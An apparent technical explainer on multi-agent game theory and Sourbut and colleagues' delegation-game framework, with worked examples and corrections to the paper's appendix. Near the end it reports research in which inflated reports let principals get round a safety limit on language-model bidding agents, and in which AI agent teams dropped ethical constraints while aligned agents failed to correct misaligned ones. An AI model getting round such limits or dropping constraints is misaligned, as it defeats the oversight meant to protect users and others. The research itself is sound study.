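This is a smoothness argument for costs, with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The signs change when we minimise costs, so the bound is λ/(1 − μ). Step 3 requires whole numbers because, when b = 1, three times the difference between the two sides is (a − 1)(a − 2), which is negative only when a is strictly between 1 and 2.

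Three drivers and six roads are enough to reach 5/2. Call the roads A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3. Each driver has a short route and a long one:

| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all drivers take their short routes, every road has one user and each driver loses 2 minutes. If all take their long routes, each A road has two users and each B road has one, so each driver loses 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. A driver who then switched to the short route would share one road with two other drivers and another with one, and would lose 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, so everyone taking the long route is an equilibrium.

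Everyone taking the short routes is also an equilibrium, so this network has a price of stability of 1. Over all linear congestion games, the price of stability can be as high as 1 + √3/3, or about 1.58. Even the best equilibrium can therefore have over 50% more total delay than the optimum, and the worst can have far more. If traffic is a continuous flow instead of individual drivers, the equilibrium is unique and its total delay is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

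### When small groups can deviate together

Two bands that are stuck gathering would start to hunt if they could switch together. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when groups of limited size can coordinate in this way. In its model, all agents maximise the same welfare function, and a profile is a k-strong equilibrium if no group of up to k agents can raise welfare by changing its actions together. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when k = 1, and when k is the total number of agents, only the optimum qualifies.

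Such an equilibrium always exists in common-interest games, because no group can improve on the optimum. Without common interests, it may not exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, any player who cooperates would gain by defecting, and two players who both defect would gain by switching to cooperation together, so no strategy profile is stable against both individual and joint changes.

The smoothness proof also works with groups in place of players. We require that when a randomly chosen group of a given size switches to its part of the optimum, the average resulting welfare is at least λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s). No group can gain by switching at a k-strong equilibrium, so welfare is again at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum. In the mammoth hunt, the only pair is the whole group, so for groups of two, λ = 1 and μ = 0, and no welfare is lost.

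Covering problems show how much small groups might help. Agents have to cover valuable targets, and each target counts once however many agents cover it. Suppose one camera can watch a door or a window, and another can watch the same door or a blank wall. If the first watches the door and the second the wall, neither can increase coverage by turning alone. But if both turn, they cover the door and the window. If the door and window are equally valuable, the first arrangement achieves half the best possible coverage, which is the worst possible result when no agent can improve coverage by moving alone. In *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues calculate the share of the best coverage that 20 agents are guaranteed to reach. It rises from 1/2 when agents act alone to 1 when all 20 can move together. They find the exact value for each group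 size in between by solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The number of constraints grows only with the cube of the number of agents.

Other tasks give small groups no such advantage. If a mammoth hunt fails unless five bands join, four bands that switch together from gathering to hunting achieve nothing. The outcome where every band gathers is therefore stable against groups of up to four, and the guarantee jumps only when five bands can agree to switch together.

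Larger groups also have more joint actions to compare. When groups take turns improving their actions, each additional group member multiplies the worst-case number of comparisons by 1/(1 − 1/m), where m is the number of actions per agent. This factor is 2 for agents with two actions and 1.11 for agents with ten. Ferguson and colleagues do not consider this increase drastic, but the procedure is slow for any group size because it can require as many comparisons as there are joint actions.

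### Individual and collective capability

The price of anarchy is a property of the game. Sourbut and colleagues define two measures of how capably particular agents play it, one for individual agents and one for the group.

Individual capability (IC) measures how close an agent comes to a best response. Holding the other players' strategies fixed, it is

IC = (payoff received − worst possible payoff) / (best possible payoff − worst possible payoff),

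where both extremes are over the agent's own strategies. An agent with an IC of 1 − ε plays an ε-best response, and a profile in which every agent does so is an ε-equilibrium. The formula is the same as Kosoy's measure of one player's effect on another, except that Kosoy uses the other player's payoff. IC does not depend on why an agent falls short, which could be a miscalculation, a lack of time or occasional random actions.

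Collective capability (CC) starts from the worst result that the agents' individual capabilities allow. Let w₀ be the welfare of the worst exact equilibrium, w_ε that of the worst ε-equilibrium, and w* attainable welfare. Agents have a collective capability of CC if they are sure of a welfare of at least

w_ε + CC·(w* − w₀).

For agents with an IC of 1, w_ε equals w₀, and CC is the share of the gap between worst-equilibrium and attainable welfare that they recover. Two bands that both gather have a CC of (4 − 3.8)/(20 − 3.8) = 0.01, and two that hunt have a CC of 1. Adding 10 to every payoff changes the price of anarchy but not CC, because CC uses only differences in welfare.

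Subtracting the guaranteed welfare from w* gives a limit on welfare regret:

w* − W(s) ≤ (w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)·(w* − w₀).

The first term is the additional harm that individual errors can cause, and the second is the part of the equilibrium loss that the agents fail to recover. Agents with imperfect IC may fall short of the optimum even if CC is 1.

Sourbut and colleagues want the measures to be independent, so that agents can have an IC of 1 and a CC of 1 in any game. These definitions don't allow that in the prisoner's dilemma if we calculate both measures from the same strategy profile. An IC of 1 for both players requires both to defect, and then CC is 0. When both cooperate, each does as badly as it can given the other's choice, so each has an IC of 0.

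In their simulations, they set a value of IC, use it only to calculate w_ε, and then select outcomes by their welfare. IC is therefore better understood as describing how an agent would play on its own, and CC as describing what the agents achieve together. For this reason, estimating the two from data requires observing the agents both alone and together.

CC covers any means of cooperation, including communication, commitments, norms and institutions. Sourbut and colleagues choose not to write these into the game, because doing so would mix the agents' ability to cooperate with the agreement between their preferences. For example, if two prisoners can sign a binding contract, writing this into the game makes signing one of their strategies, and they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

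### Small errors and large losses

Even an IC of 0.99 may allow a large loss of welfare. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any allowed error ε, however small, there is a game whose only equilibrium gives every player its best payoff, but which also has an ε-equilibrium that gives the players almost nothing.

Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. The table shows a player's payoff for its own choice (rows) and the other's choice (columns).

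| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is always the best choice, so perfect players both play A and get 1,000 each. If both play B instead, each gets 0.99. Switching would give either player at most 1, and the worst option would give 0, so both have an IC of 0.99. Together they receive 1.98 out of an attainable 2,000.

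IC measures each choice against what is possible given the other player's choice. Once one player has chosen B, the other can get at most 1, and a mistake that loses 0.01 barely lowers IC. Yet each mistake reduces what the other player could get by 999. B scores well only because C is also available. Without C, B would be the worst option and have an IC of 0.

Many games do not allow this. Sourbut and colleagues borrow a robustness condition from earlier work on approximate equilibria. A game is (ε, Δ)-robust if every ε-equilibrium lies within a distance Δ of an exact equilibrium. In terms of total welfare, errors can then cost at most

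w₀ − w_ε ≤ 2Δ · Σᵢ (player i's best payoff − its worst payoff).

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with an IC of 0.99 must defect at least 99% of the time, because cooperating always lowers its payoff by 1. If we measure distance by the change in a player's probabilities, Δ is 0.01 and the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 6 = 0.12. The true loss is 0, since occasional cooperation only raises welfare. In the game with A, B and C, the ε-equilibrium has nothing in common with the exact one, so Δ is 1 and the bound of 4,000 is useless.

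The price of anarchy in linear congestion games also rises only modestly when drivers are slightly out of equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues allow each driver's cost to exceed that of any alternative by up to a fraction ε. For ε up to 1/3, the price of anarchy is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), so an ε of 10% raises it from 2.5 to about 2.9.

### What learning can secure

Equilibrium analysis leaves open how the players arrive at their strategies. Many learning algorithms guarantee "no regret", which means that in the long run a player's average payoff is at least what any single fixed action would have given it against the same play by the others. (This regret belongs to one player and is different from welfare regret.)

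The smoothness bound applies to such learners too, even if their behaviour never converges. Step 1 of its proof requires only that no player would have gained by always playing its part of the optimum, and the no-regret property guarantees this on average. Average welfare is therefore at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum in the long run.

No-regret play results in a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions under which no player would gain, on average, by committing to one fixed action in advance. This condition does not rule out bad outcomes. Two bands that gather in every round have no regret, because a band that had always hunted would have received 1 per round instead of 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, no-regret learners end up defecting in almost every round.

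Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, prove limits on how quickly learning algorithms can lead players to a good equilibrium, even when one exists. They consider two players with n actions each who want a coarse correlated equilibrium with nearly the highest possible welfare. If the required accuracy is high, learners with realistic computing power need roughly n rounds in the worst case, unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt). Without the welfare requirement, the number of rounds for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of n.

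The limit holds even if both players know the whole payoff table and can coordinate their learning. The proof uses the fact that the players randomise independently in each round, so T rounds produce a mixture of T pairs of independent strategies. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a good mixture with far fewer than n pairs would also solve the hard problem of approximating the largest group of nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. A central planner who can correlate the players' actions freely avoids this obstacle and can compute the best coarse correlated equilibrium with a linear programme. The limit is modest in one respect, since n rounds are enough for a player to try each of its actions once.

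Learning is easier in games where smoothness guarantees nearly full efficiency. Anagnostides and Sandholm show that if the guarantee λ/(1 + μ) approaches 1 quickly enough as the number of players grows, certain no-regret algorithms approach a profile in which almost all players are close to a best response. A small share of the players may still have a lot to gain by changing their strategies. Economists have found nearly full efficiency in many large markets, where each participant has little influence on the result.

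Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, take a different approach. Their agents all follow a rule designed to maximise welfare, and each sends the others a single bit per round. Payoffs must be below 1, and the agents share a small number ε between 0 and 1, which here is a setting of the algorithm. The procedure has three steps:

1. In each round of an exploration phase, every agent picks an action at random, observes its own payoff u, and broadcasts a 1 with probability ε^(1 − u) and a 0 otherwise.
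2. If all agents broadcast a 1, each adds a point to the action it has just played.
3. After the exploration phase, each agent permanently plays the action with the most points.

An agent with a higher payoff is more likely to broadcast a 1. Multiplying the agents' probabilities gives ε^(n − W) as the probability that all n agents broadcast a 1, where W is the welfare of the outcome. Outcomes with higher welfare therefore earn points more often, although no agent learns another's payoff or action.

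We can use the scheme in the prisoner's dilemma by dividing all payoffs by 4 and setting ε to 0.0016. If both players cooperate, the probability that both broadcast a 1 is 0.16%. This probability falls to a fifth of that value if one player defects and to a twenty-fifth if both do. On average, cooperation earns five times as many points as defection, so both players are likely to end up cooperating.

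Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the total welfare lost grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They also tested the method on random games with ten agents. In one of these games, an older algorithm that needs no communication averaged about 11% below the optimum over 10 billion steps.

The guarantee can require a very long exploration phase. For the prisoner's dilemma with these settings, the formula gives more than a billion rounds. If the payoffs are divided by just over 3 and ε is chosen optimally for that scale, it still gives more than a million. This is a conservative worst-case figure, and cooperation should be well ahead after tens of thousands of rounds.

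The scheme also needs a unique optimum. Route choice has two, because either car could take the Autobahn while the other takes the beachfront road. These two outcomes give each car the same number of points for each road, so its choice depends on the remaining outcomes. Sharing the Autobahn is better than sharing the beachfront road, so both cars choose the Autobahn and end up in the equilibrium they should have avoided. Agents that can observe one another's actions can avoid this by counting points for whole outcomes.

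Above all, the agents have to follow the rule. A player in the prisoner's dilemma that cared only about its own payoff would defect as soon as the other had committed to cooperation. The scheme therefore lets agents find the optimum but does not remove the incentive to abandon it. For agents that can observe one another's actions, Kiremitci and colleagues suggest a variant in which an agent broadcasts a 1 only if it has just played a best response. This restricts the search to pure equilibria, and the agents learn the best of them. Two bands using this variant would learn to hunt together and have no reason to stop, while two prisoners using it would learn to defect.

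## Why individually aligned agents can still serve their principals badly

When cars choose routes, the same pair of roads can be a good result for the cars and a poor one for their passengers. Sourbut and colleagues model such situations as delegation games, which consist of the agents' strategy profiles, a utility function uᵢ for each agent i, and a utility function ûᵢ for its principal. Each principal has exactly one agent, leaves every decision to it, and receives the payoff that ûᵢ assigns to the agents' joint choice.

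The two sets of payoffs define two games with the same strategies. The agents' payoffs determine best responses and equilibria, while the principals' payoffs determine how good the result is. As before, W(s) and w* are the agents' attained and attainable welfare, and Ŵ(s) and ŵ* are the same quantities for the principals. Sourbut and colleagues want to limit the principals' regret, ŵ* − Ŵ(s).

They sort the causes of this loss into problems of control, between an agent and its own principal, and problems of cooperation, between agents. Either kind can come from differing preferences or from a lack of ability. Individual alignment (IA) and collective alignment (CA) measure the role of preferences in control and cooperation respectively, while individual capability (IC) and collective capability (CC) measure the role of ability.

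### Loyal agents

An agent is loyal if its IA is 1, meaning it has exactly its principal's preferences. Two loyal agents can still lose almost everything their principals could have had, even when each plays a best response to the other. The earlier prisoner's dilemma with a normalised regret of 0.98 is one example, and Sourbut and colleagues prove the general result (their Lemma 2) with a family of such games.

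Take any small positive number x. Each principal gets 1 − x/2 if both agents cooperate and x/2 if both defect. If only one defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. The proof has three steps:

1. Loyal agents have the same preferences as their principals, so the agent game has the same equilibria as the principal game.
2. Defection always gives an agent x/2 more than cooperation, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and agents with an IC of 1 play it.
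3. The principals receive x in total when they could have had 2 − x. Dividing the regret of 2 − 2x by the ideal range of 2 gives 1 − x, which is as close to 1 as we like.

(The printed proof subtracts attained welfare from ideal instead of attainable welfare in the last step, which would give 1 − x/2.)

The loss is large because each agent ignores its effect on the other principal. When x is 0.01, defecting leaves an agent's own principal 0.005 better off and the other principal 0.995 worse off, so a loyal agent always defects.

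In this game, the principals would do better with less control over their agents. An agent's IC here is the probability that it defects. If both agents had an IC of 0.9, each would cooperate by mistake a tenth of the time, and the principals' expected total would rise from 0.01 to 0.21.

### Disloyal agents with good results

Full individual alignment is not necessary for a good result either. The table shows the outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, one of the four test games, when both agents have the same kind of utility function and each plays its best response. The IA scores use the Euclidean norm and centring on the mean.

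| What each agent maximises | IA | What it does | Principals' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own principal's payoff | 1 | Defects | 2 |
| The sum of both principals' payoffs | 0.42 | Cooperates | 4 |
| The other principal's payoff | 0.05 | Cooperates | 4 |
| The negative of its own principal's payoff | 0 | Cooperates | 4 |

The second row is the example of agents that care about the group. Their IA is so low because the sum of the payoffs has a correlation of only 0.32 with either principal's own payoff.

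In the last row, both agents want their own principals to do badly. Each cooperates whatever the other does, because cooperating always lowers its principal's payoff by 1. Together, these choices give the principals their best joint result. The agents are in a prisoner's dilemma with the strategies swapped, since each would prefer mutual defection, which leaves its own principal with 1 instead of 2. If they could make a binding agreement, they would both defect, and the principals' total would fall to 2. More cooperation between agents therefore benefits the principals only if the agents' preferences are suitable.

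The quality of a result is therefore poor evidence about the agents that produced it. Großmann argues that harmful outcomes alone do not prove that a system was misaligned, and that a misaligned system may cause no harm. The first and last rows of the table are an example of each.

Misaligned agents can also serve a single user well. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reports simulations in which a user, Alice, deals with a committee of up to five or six agents whose preferences differ from hers. Even in her worst equilibrium, Alice usually did better than the theoretical guarantee, and adding agents helped her. Committees with lower misalignment scores gave her higher utility, however. Alice also has no other principal to compete with, so the simulations do not include the conflict that makes loyal agents defect.

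### Calibration

Suppose the agents are loyal, play perfectly and cooperate perfectly, so that IA, IC and CC are all 1. Sourbut and colleagues originally required that such agents achieve the greatest possible welfare for their principals, but they could prove only that the result is Pareto-efficient for the principals.

This follows because agents with perfect capabilities maximise the sum of their own utilities. Because they are loyal, each agent's utility is its principal's utility multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Any outcome that was better for one principal and no worse for the rest would give the agents a larger sum, so they would already have chosen it.

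However, principals can lose welfare when the positive numbers differ between agents. Suppose the second agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are ten times its principal's, while the first agent's equal its principal's. Both agents are loyal. Their total is 22 if both cooperate and 30 if only the second defects, so perfectly cooperative agents choose the latter. Their principals then receive 0 and 3, a total of 3, when mutual cooperation would have given them a total of 4. The same happens with any multiplier above 2.

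Calibration is how closely the weights that the agents' joint choices give the principals match the weights in the principals' welfare function. Sourbut and colleagues measure it with the ratio rᵢ = m̂ᵢ/mᵢ, where m̂ᵢ and mᵢ are the magnitudes of the principal's and the agent's payoffs (the measure of preference strength that CA also uses). In the example, the ratios are 1 and 1/10. If all ratios are equal, the agents' welfare and the principals' welfare rank outcomes identically, and loyal agents with perfect capabilities achieve ŵ*.

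It is odd to call the agreement in this example cooperation, because the first principal gets 0 and would get 1 if the agents did not cooperate at all. In their appendix, Sourbut and colleagues describe cooperative success as mutual gain, perhaps compared with what the players would get without cooperating, but CC measures only the total. Requiring mutual gain would reduce the loss but not remove it. If the agents must leave each principal with at least 1 on average and can randomize together, their best plan is to toss a fair coin to choose between mutual cooperation and exploiting the first principal. The principals then receive 1 and 2.5 on average, a total of 3.5.

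The same scaling does not reduce total welfare in the other three test games, if the principals' payoffs are those in the table of games. In the mammoth hunt, the two bands still hunt because they agree about everything. In matching pennies, the second player now wins every round, but the total stays at 0. In route choice, the second car gets the Autobahn, and the principals still receive a total of 8. Poor calibration can therefore change who benefits without changing total welfare.

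A utility function has no natural scale, so the claim that one agent's payoffs are ten times as large as its principal's needs interpretation. Sourbut and colleagues take the scale to describe the compromises the agents make. These compromises could come from the principals' instructions, from exchange rates between goods, or from what each agent can produce with a given resource. They cite a result that any Pareto-efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so every efficient compromise could be described this way.

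The result can fail when agents must choose one definite outcome, because they can reach a compromise that no set of weights describes. If both cars take the Autobahn, each gets 3, and none of the other three combinations of roads is better for one car without being worse for the other. Yet whatever the weights, letting one car or the other have the Autobahn to itself gives a larger weighted sum. The result holds if the cars can randomise jointly, since tossing a coin for the Autobahn gives each of them 4 on average. In either case, we can find the weights only by observing how agents settle conflicts, so in this respect calibration is closer to a measure of conduct than of preferences.

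### A bound on the principals' regret

Theorem 1 of *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* combines these sources of loss in one inequality. Let ŝ be a profile that is best for the principals, and s the one the agents play. Write v̂ᵢ and vᵢ for the normalised utilities of principal i and its agent. As in the bound on alignment loss, K limits how far two normalised utilities can differ at a single outcome, as a multiple of the distance between them. The derivation goes as follows:

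1. The constants in the principals' utilities cancel, so their regret is Σᵢ m̂ᵢ·[v̂ᵢ(ŝ) − v̂ᵢ(s)].
2. Replace each principal's normalised utility with its agent's. At any one outcome the two differ by at most 2K·(1 − IAᵢ), since the distance between them is 2(1 − IAᵢ). The replacement happens at two outcomes, ŝ and s, so it costs at most 4K·m̂ᵢ·(1 − IAᵢ) for each principal.
3. What remains is Σᵢ m̂ᵢ·[vᵢ(ŝ) − vᵢ(s)]. Converting back to the agents' own units turns this into Σᵢ rᵢ·[uᵢ(ŝ) − uᵢ(s)].
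4. Choose one common ratio r between the smallest and the largest rᵢ, and split each rᵢ into r and rᵢ − r. The common part adds up to r·[W(ŝ) − W(s)], which is at most r·[w* − W(s)]. The rest is the remainder R = Σᵢ (rᵢ − r)·[uᵢ(ŝ) − uᵢ(s)].
5. Finally, replace the agents' regret, w* − W(s), with the limit from the previous section, where w₀ is the welfare of their worst equilibrium and w_ε the lowest welfare that their individual errors allow.

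The result, in sums instead of averages, is

ŵ* − Ŵ(s) ≤ 4K·Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r·(w₀ − w_ε) + r·(1 − CC)·(w* − w₀) + R.

The four terms on the right are the costs of misalignment, of individual errors, of failed cooperation and of poor calibration. (The original statement divides the first and last terms by the number of players.)

R depends on the outcome, so it is useful to have a limit that doesn't. Proposition 9 sets r to the sum of the principals' magnitudes divided by the sum of the agents', and shows that

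R ≤ 2K·Σᵢ |m̂ᵢ − r·mᵢ|·m(vᵢ − μ),

where μ is the normalised stand-in for the agents' welfare that CA uses and m(vᵢ − μ) is agent i's distance from it. The proof replaces each vᵢ with μ, which costs at most 2K times the distance. The terms that contain μ then cancel, because this choice of r makes the numbers m̂ᵢ − r·mᵢ add up to 0. The limit is 0 if all ratios are equal, or if the agents have a CA of 1 and so have nothing to compromise about.

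When loyal agents play the prisoner's dilemma, the bound is exact. IA is 1, the agents make no errors and the ratios are equal, so only the cooperation term remains. That term is 4 − 2 = 2, which equals the principals' loss.

With hostile agents, the bound is almost uninformative. Under the maximum norm with midpoint centring, each principal has a magnitude of 1.5, so the misalignment term is 4 × (1.5 + 1.5) = 12. The cooperation term adds 2, for a bound of 14. No outcome of the game has a regret above 2, and the actual regret is 0.

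This weakness is general. With that norm and centring, the gap between a principal's best and worst payoffs is 2m̂ᵢ, and the misalignment term is 4m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ). When IAᵢ is below 1/2, the term exceeds the most the principal could lose. The theorem is therefore most useful for agents that are close to loyal.

### The route game in full

The worked example of the two cars and their passengers comes from the paper's appendix. The table compares the value of each pair of roads to the cars with its value to the passengers.

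| Roads (car 1, car 2) | Cars' total | Passengers' total | Passengers' regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B, A | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| B, B | 0 | 3 | 7 |

In equilibrium both cars take the Autobahn (A), and the passengers lose 5. If the cars cooperated perfectly, they would take different roads. The cars' total is 8 whichever car gets the Autobahn, but the passengers' regret is 4 in one case and 0 in the other.

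Loyal cars can still serve their passengers badly. Two loyal cars have one equilibrium at the passengers' best outcome, with car 1 on the beachfront road (B) and car 2 on the Autobahn. They have another with the roads swapped, which leaves the passengers 4 worse off. Neither car gains by switching away from it, because the first passenger is indifferent between the roads when car 2 is on the beachfront, and the second passenger is indifferent when car 1 is on the Autobahn.

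The worked example gives the original cars an IC of 0.9 and 0.7 and a CC of 0.5. The Autobahn is always the better road for a car, so its IC is the probability that it takes the Autobahn, which we can write as p₁ and p₂. The cars' expected total is

W = 8p₁ + 8p₂ − 10p₁p₂.

If p₁ is at least 0.9 and p₂ is at least 0.7, the lowest possible total is 6, which happens when both cars always take the Autobahn. That is also the equilibrium total, so individual errors cannot lower the guarantee in this game. A CC of 0.5 then means a total of at least 7, halfway between 6 and 8.

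The cars reach exactly 7 on the curve p₂ = (8p₁ − 7)/(10p₁ − 8). (The appendix prints the denominator as 10p₁ − 4.) They reach at least 7 in two separate regions:

- If p₁ is at most 1/2 and p₂ is on or above the curve, car 1 often takes the beachfront road. The passengers get between 7.5 and 10, so their regret is between 0 and 2.5.
- If p₁ is at least 7/8 and p₂ is on or below the curve, car 1 nearly always takes the Autobahn. The passengers get between 5.5 and 6, so their regret is between 4 and 4.5.

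Overall, the passengers' regret can be anywhere from 0 to 2.5 or from 4 to 4.5. The values in between would also be possible if the cars could correlate their choices, for example by tossing a shared coin. The appendix gives the range as 0.875 to 4.5, which is correct only if the cars reach a total of exactly 7.

We can compare these figures with Theorem 1, again using the maximum norm. The passengers' magnitudes are 1 and 3, and both cars have a magnitude of 3, so the calibration ratios are 1/3 and 1. (The appendix has them the wrong way round.) The common ratio r is 4/6, or 2/3.

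| Source of loss | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 4 × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6) | 4.67 |
| Individual errors | 2/3 × (6 − 6) | 0 |
| Failed cooperation | 2/3 × 0.5 × (8 − 6) | 0.67 |
| Poor calibration | 2 × (1 × 2/3 + 1 × 2/3) | 2.67 |
| Total | | 8 |

The worst outcome in the game has a regret of 7, so the bound of 8 excludes no outcomes. The individual terms still suggest where to look for improvement. Perfect cooperation between the cars would lower the bound by only 0.67, while the first car's misalignment contributes 2.67.

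### Are all the conditions necessary?

Sourbut and colleagues prove that their four measures are "orthogonal". For any delegation game and any three of the measures, there is another game in which those three keep their values and the fourth takes whatever value between 0 and 1 we choose. Changing IC or CC requires only that the agents play differently. To change IA, the proof leaves the agents' utilities alone and gives the principals new ones at the required distance. To change CA, it gives the agents new utilities and then adjusts the principals' to restore IA. (This needs at least three outcomes. With only two, preferences are either identical or opposite unless somebody is indifferent, so IA cannot take most values.)

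The result rules out any general law that, for example, loyal agents must also cooperate well. An agent designer may still be unable to set the measures freely, because the proof changes the principals' preferences where necessary, while a designer must take those preferences as given.

In the prisoner's dilemma, perfect collective alignment between the agents is incompatible with high individual alignment. A CA of 1 requires both agents to have the same preferences, but their principals have almost opposite preferences, with an IA of only 0.05 between them. By the triangle inequality, the two agents' distances from their own principals must add up to at least the distance between the principals, so the agents' average IA can be at most 0.53.

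Sourbut and colleagues also describe solving all four problems as "in general, both necessary and sufficient" for good outcomes. Solving them is sufficient because, if IA and the agents' CA are both 1, all principals and agents have identical preferences, and agents with perfect capabilities give everyone their favourite outcome. But human principals rarely agree about everything. When they disagree, loyal agents also need calibration to guarantee the best attainable total, so calibration is in practice a fifth condition.

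Necessity holds only in a weaker sense. In the table, each condition fails once with a loss to the principals although the other conditions hold, and once without any loss. (The hostile agents maximise the negative of their own principals' payoffs.)

| What fails | A case with a loss | A case without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| IA | Hostile agents in the mammoth hunt send one band to hunt alone: 2 out of 20 | Hostile agents in the prisoner's dilemma both cooperate: 4 out of 4 |
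| IC | Both agents choose B in the game with A, B and C: 1.98 out of 2,000 | Loyal agents in the prisoner's dilemma both cooperate by mistake: 4 out of 4 |
| CC | Loyal agents in the prisoner's dilemma both defect: 2 out of 4 | Hostile agents in the prisoner's dilemma fail to agree on defection: 4 out of 4 |
| Calibration | The second agent's payoffs are ten times too large in the prisoner's dilemma: 3 out of 4 | The same scaling in route choice: 8 out of 8 |

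The first column of cases shows that a guarantee covering every game needs all of the conditions, but the second shows that particular games can turn out well when one is missing. Some games, such as matching pennies, need none of the conditions because the principals' total payoff is 0 whatever the agents do.

CA has a different role from the others. Agents can reach the best attainable total even when CA between their principals is low, as the cooperating agents in the prisoner's dilemma do. A high CA between agents protects against the effects of poor calibration.

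### Simulated games

To test the bounds, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9, with 25 games at each step. They drew each player's preferences at random and rotated them until IA and CA had the required values. They then calculated the equilibria and the range of agent welfare that the given IC and CC allowed, and averaged the principals' welfare over all outcomes in that range.

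The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Collective alignment limited how well the principals could do even when everything else was close to ideal. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, and suggest that coordination is easy when there are so few outcomes. They cite as evidence that welfare had a "gentler slope" as individual alignment increased. This is puzzling, because a gentle slope would normally mean that a measure matters less.

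Repeating the exercise with up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the fixed measures at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gave the same general pattern, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. In another 100,000 simulated games, calibration varied. When one player's ratio was 1.4 or 2 and the others' was 1, the principals could lose welfare even if the agents were loyal and had no regret of their own.

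The simulations are better evidence about how tight the bounds are than about how real agents behave. They don't model learning, negotiation or mistakes. The games have random payoffs, so structures like the prisoner's dilemma appear only by chance. The simulations also use only pure strategies, because no available method can find every mixed approximate equilibrium of a large game. A game like matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so its worst-equilibrium welfare w₀ is undefined in these simulations.

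Applying the theorem to a real system requires estimates of IC and CC, which are harder to infer than IA. If all payoffs are non-negative, Sourbut and colleagues use the lowest welfare observed when the agents act together, divided by the highest, as an upper limit on CC. This limit can be well above the true value. In the route game, CC is 0.5, but the cars' total payoff ranges from 7 to 8, so the estimate is 7/8, or 0.88. Adding 10 to each car's payoffs would raise the estimate to 27/28, or 0.96, although the cars would cooperate no better.

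### Principals who choose their instructions

In a delegation game, the agents' preferences are fixed from the start, but real principals choose their agents and tell them what to do. Sourbut and colleagues note that economists study these choices as strategic delegation, but do not model them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each principal can instruct its agent to maximise either the principal's own payoff or the sum of both payoffs. The first instruction makes the agent defect and the second makes it cooperate, so the principals' choice between instructions has the same payoff table as the original game. Each principal does better with a selfish agent, whatever the other chooses. Agents that maximise the sum would give each principal a payoff of 2 instead of 1, but neither principal has a reason to appoint one unless the other's choice depends on theirs.

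Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, studies when it is best for a principal to describe its wishes honestly to its own agent. The agent turns each possible report into an action, so the principal can get any action that some report would produce. Dube defines the agent's "within-range regret" as how much better the best of these actions is for the principal than the action that follows an honest report. This is the most the principal can gain by misreporting, with the other agents held fixed. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when no other report would produce a better action for the principal.

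In automated bidding, for example, an advertiser tells a program what an advertisement slot is worth, and the program bids that amount. Reporting the true value is optimal if the winner pays the second-highest bid. But if the winner pays its own bid, an honest advertiser gains nothing by winning, because it pays exactly what the slot is worth to it. It would do better to report a lower value.

The same reasoning applies to restrictions on agents. Suppose a safety rule limits bids to 40% of the reported value when the best bid would be 50% of the true value. The advertiser can escape the rule by reporting 1.25 times the true value. Dube proves that if a restriction changes the agent's behavior so that an honest principal no longer gets the best achievable result, but some other report would still get it, then honesty is no longer optimal.

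In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule that makes agents cooperate must lack one of these properties. If some report still leads to defection, each principal gains 1 by making it. If no report does, honesty is safe, but the principal has lost the option of defecting. This is a loss of capability under Dube's theorem, which covers one principal at a time. But both principals are better off without the option, since each receives 2 instead of 1.

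Dube also tested language models from five providers under a limit of this kind. With every model, honest reports yielded only part of the possible gain, and inflated reports recovered the rest. Dube imposed the limit for the experiment, so the result does not measure how far users can evade the providers' own safeguards.

Delegation can also help principals commit themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which people hand their decisions to an autonomous agent before a game starts, so they cannot change course in response to others. It reports benefits for cooperation, but also cites studies in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. Whether the option to delegate helps a group therefore depends partly on how the principals use it, which IA does not measure.

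### When alignment depends on the arrangement

A delegation game also assumes that an agent's preferences are the same whoever it works with. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks, in a simulated consultancy and a software team. The teams achieved business goals better but followed their specifications for ethical behaviour less closely. Agents working on a narrow part of a task dropped constraints that applied to the whole task, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones.

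The standard here is a behaviour specification, and the result does not measure the agents' IA or CC. But it casts doubt on measuring an agent's alignment once and using that number in a bound for a group. If dividing up a task changes what an agent takes into account, its IA can be lower in the team than alone. *Draining the Energy Commons* argues more broadly that testing agents one at a time can miss failures that arise between them.

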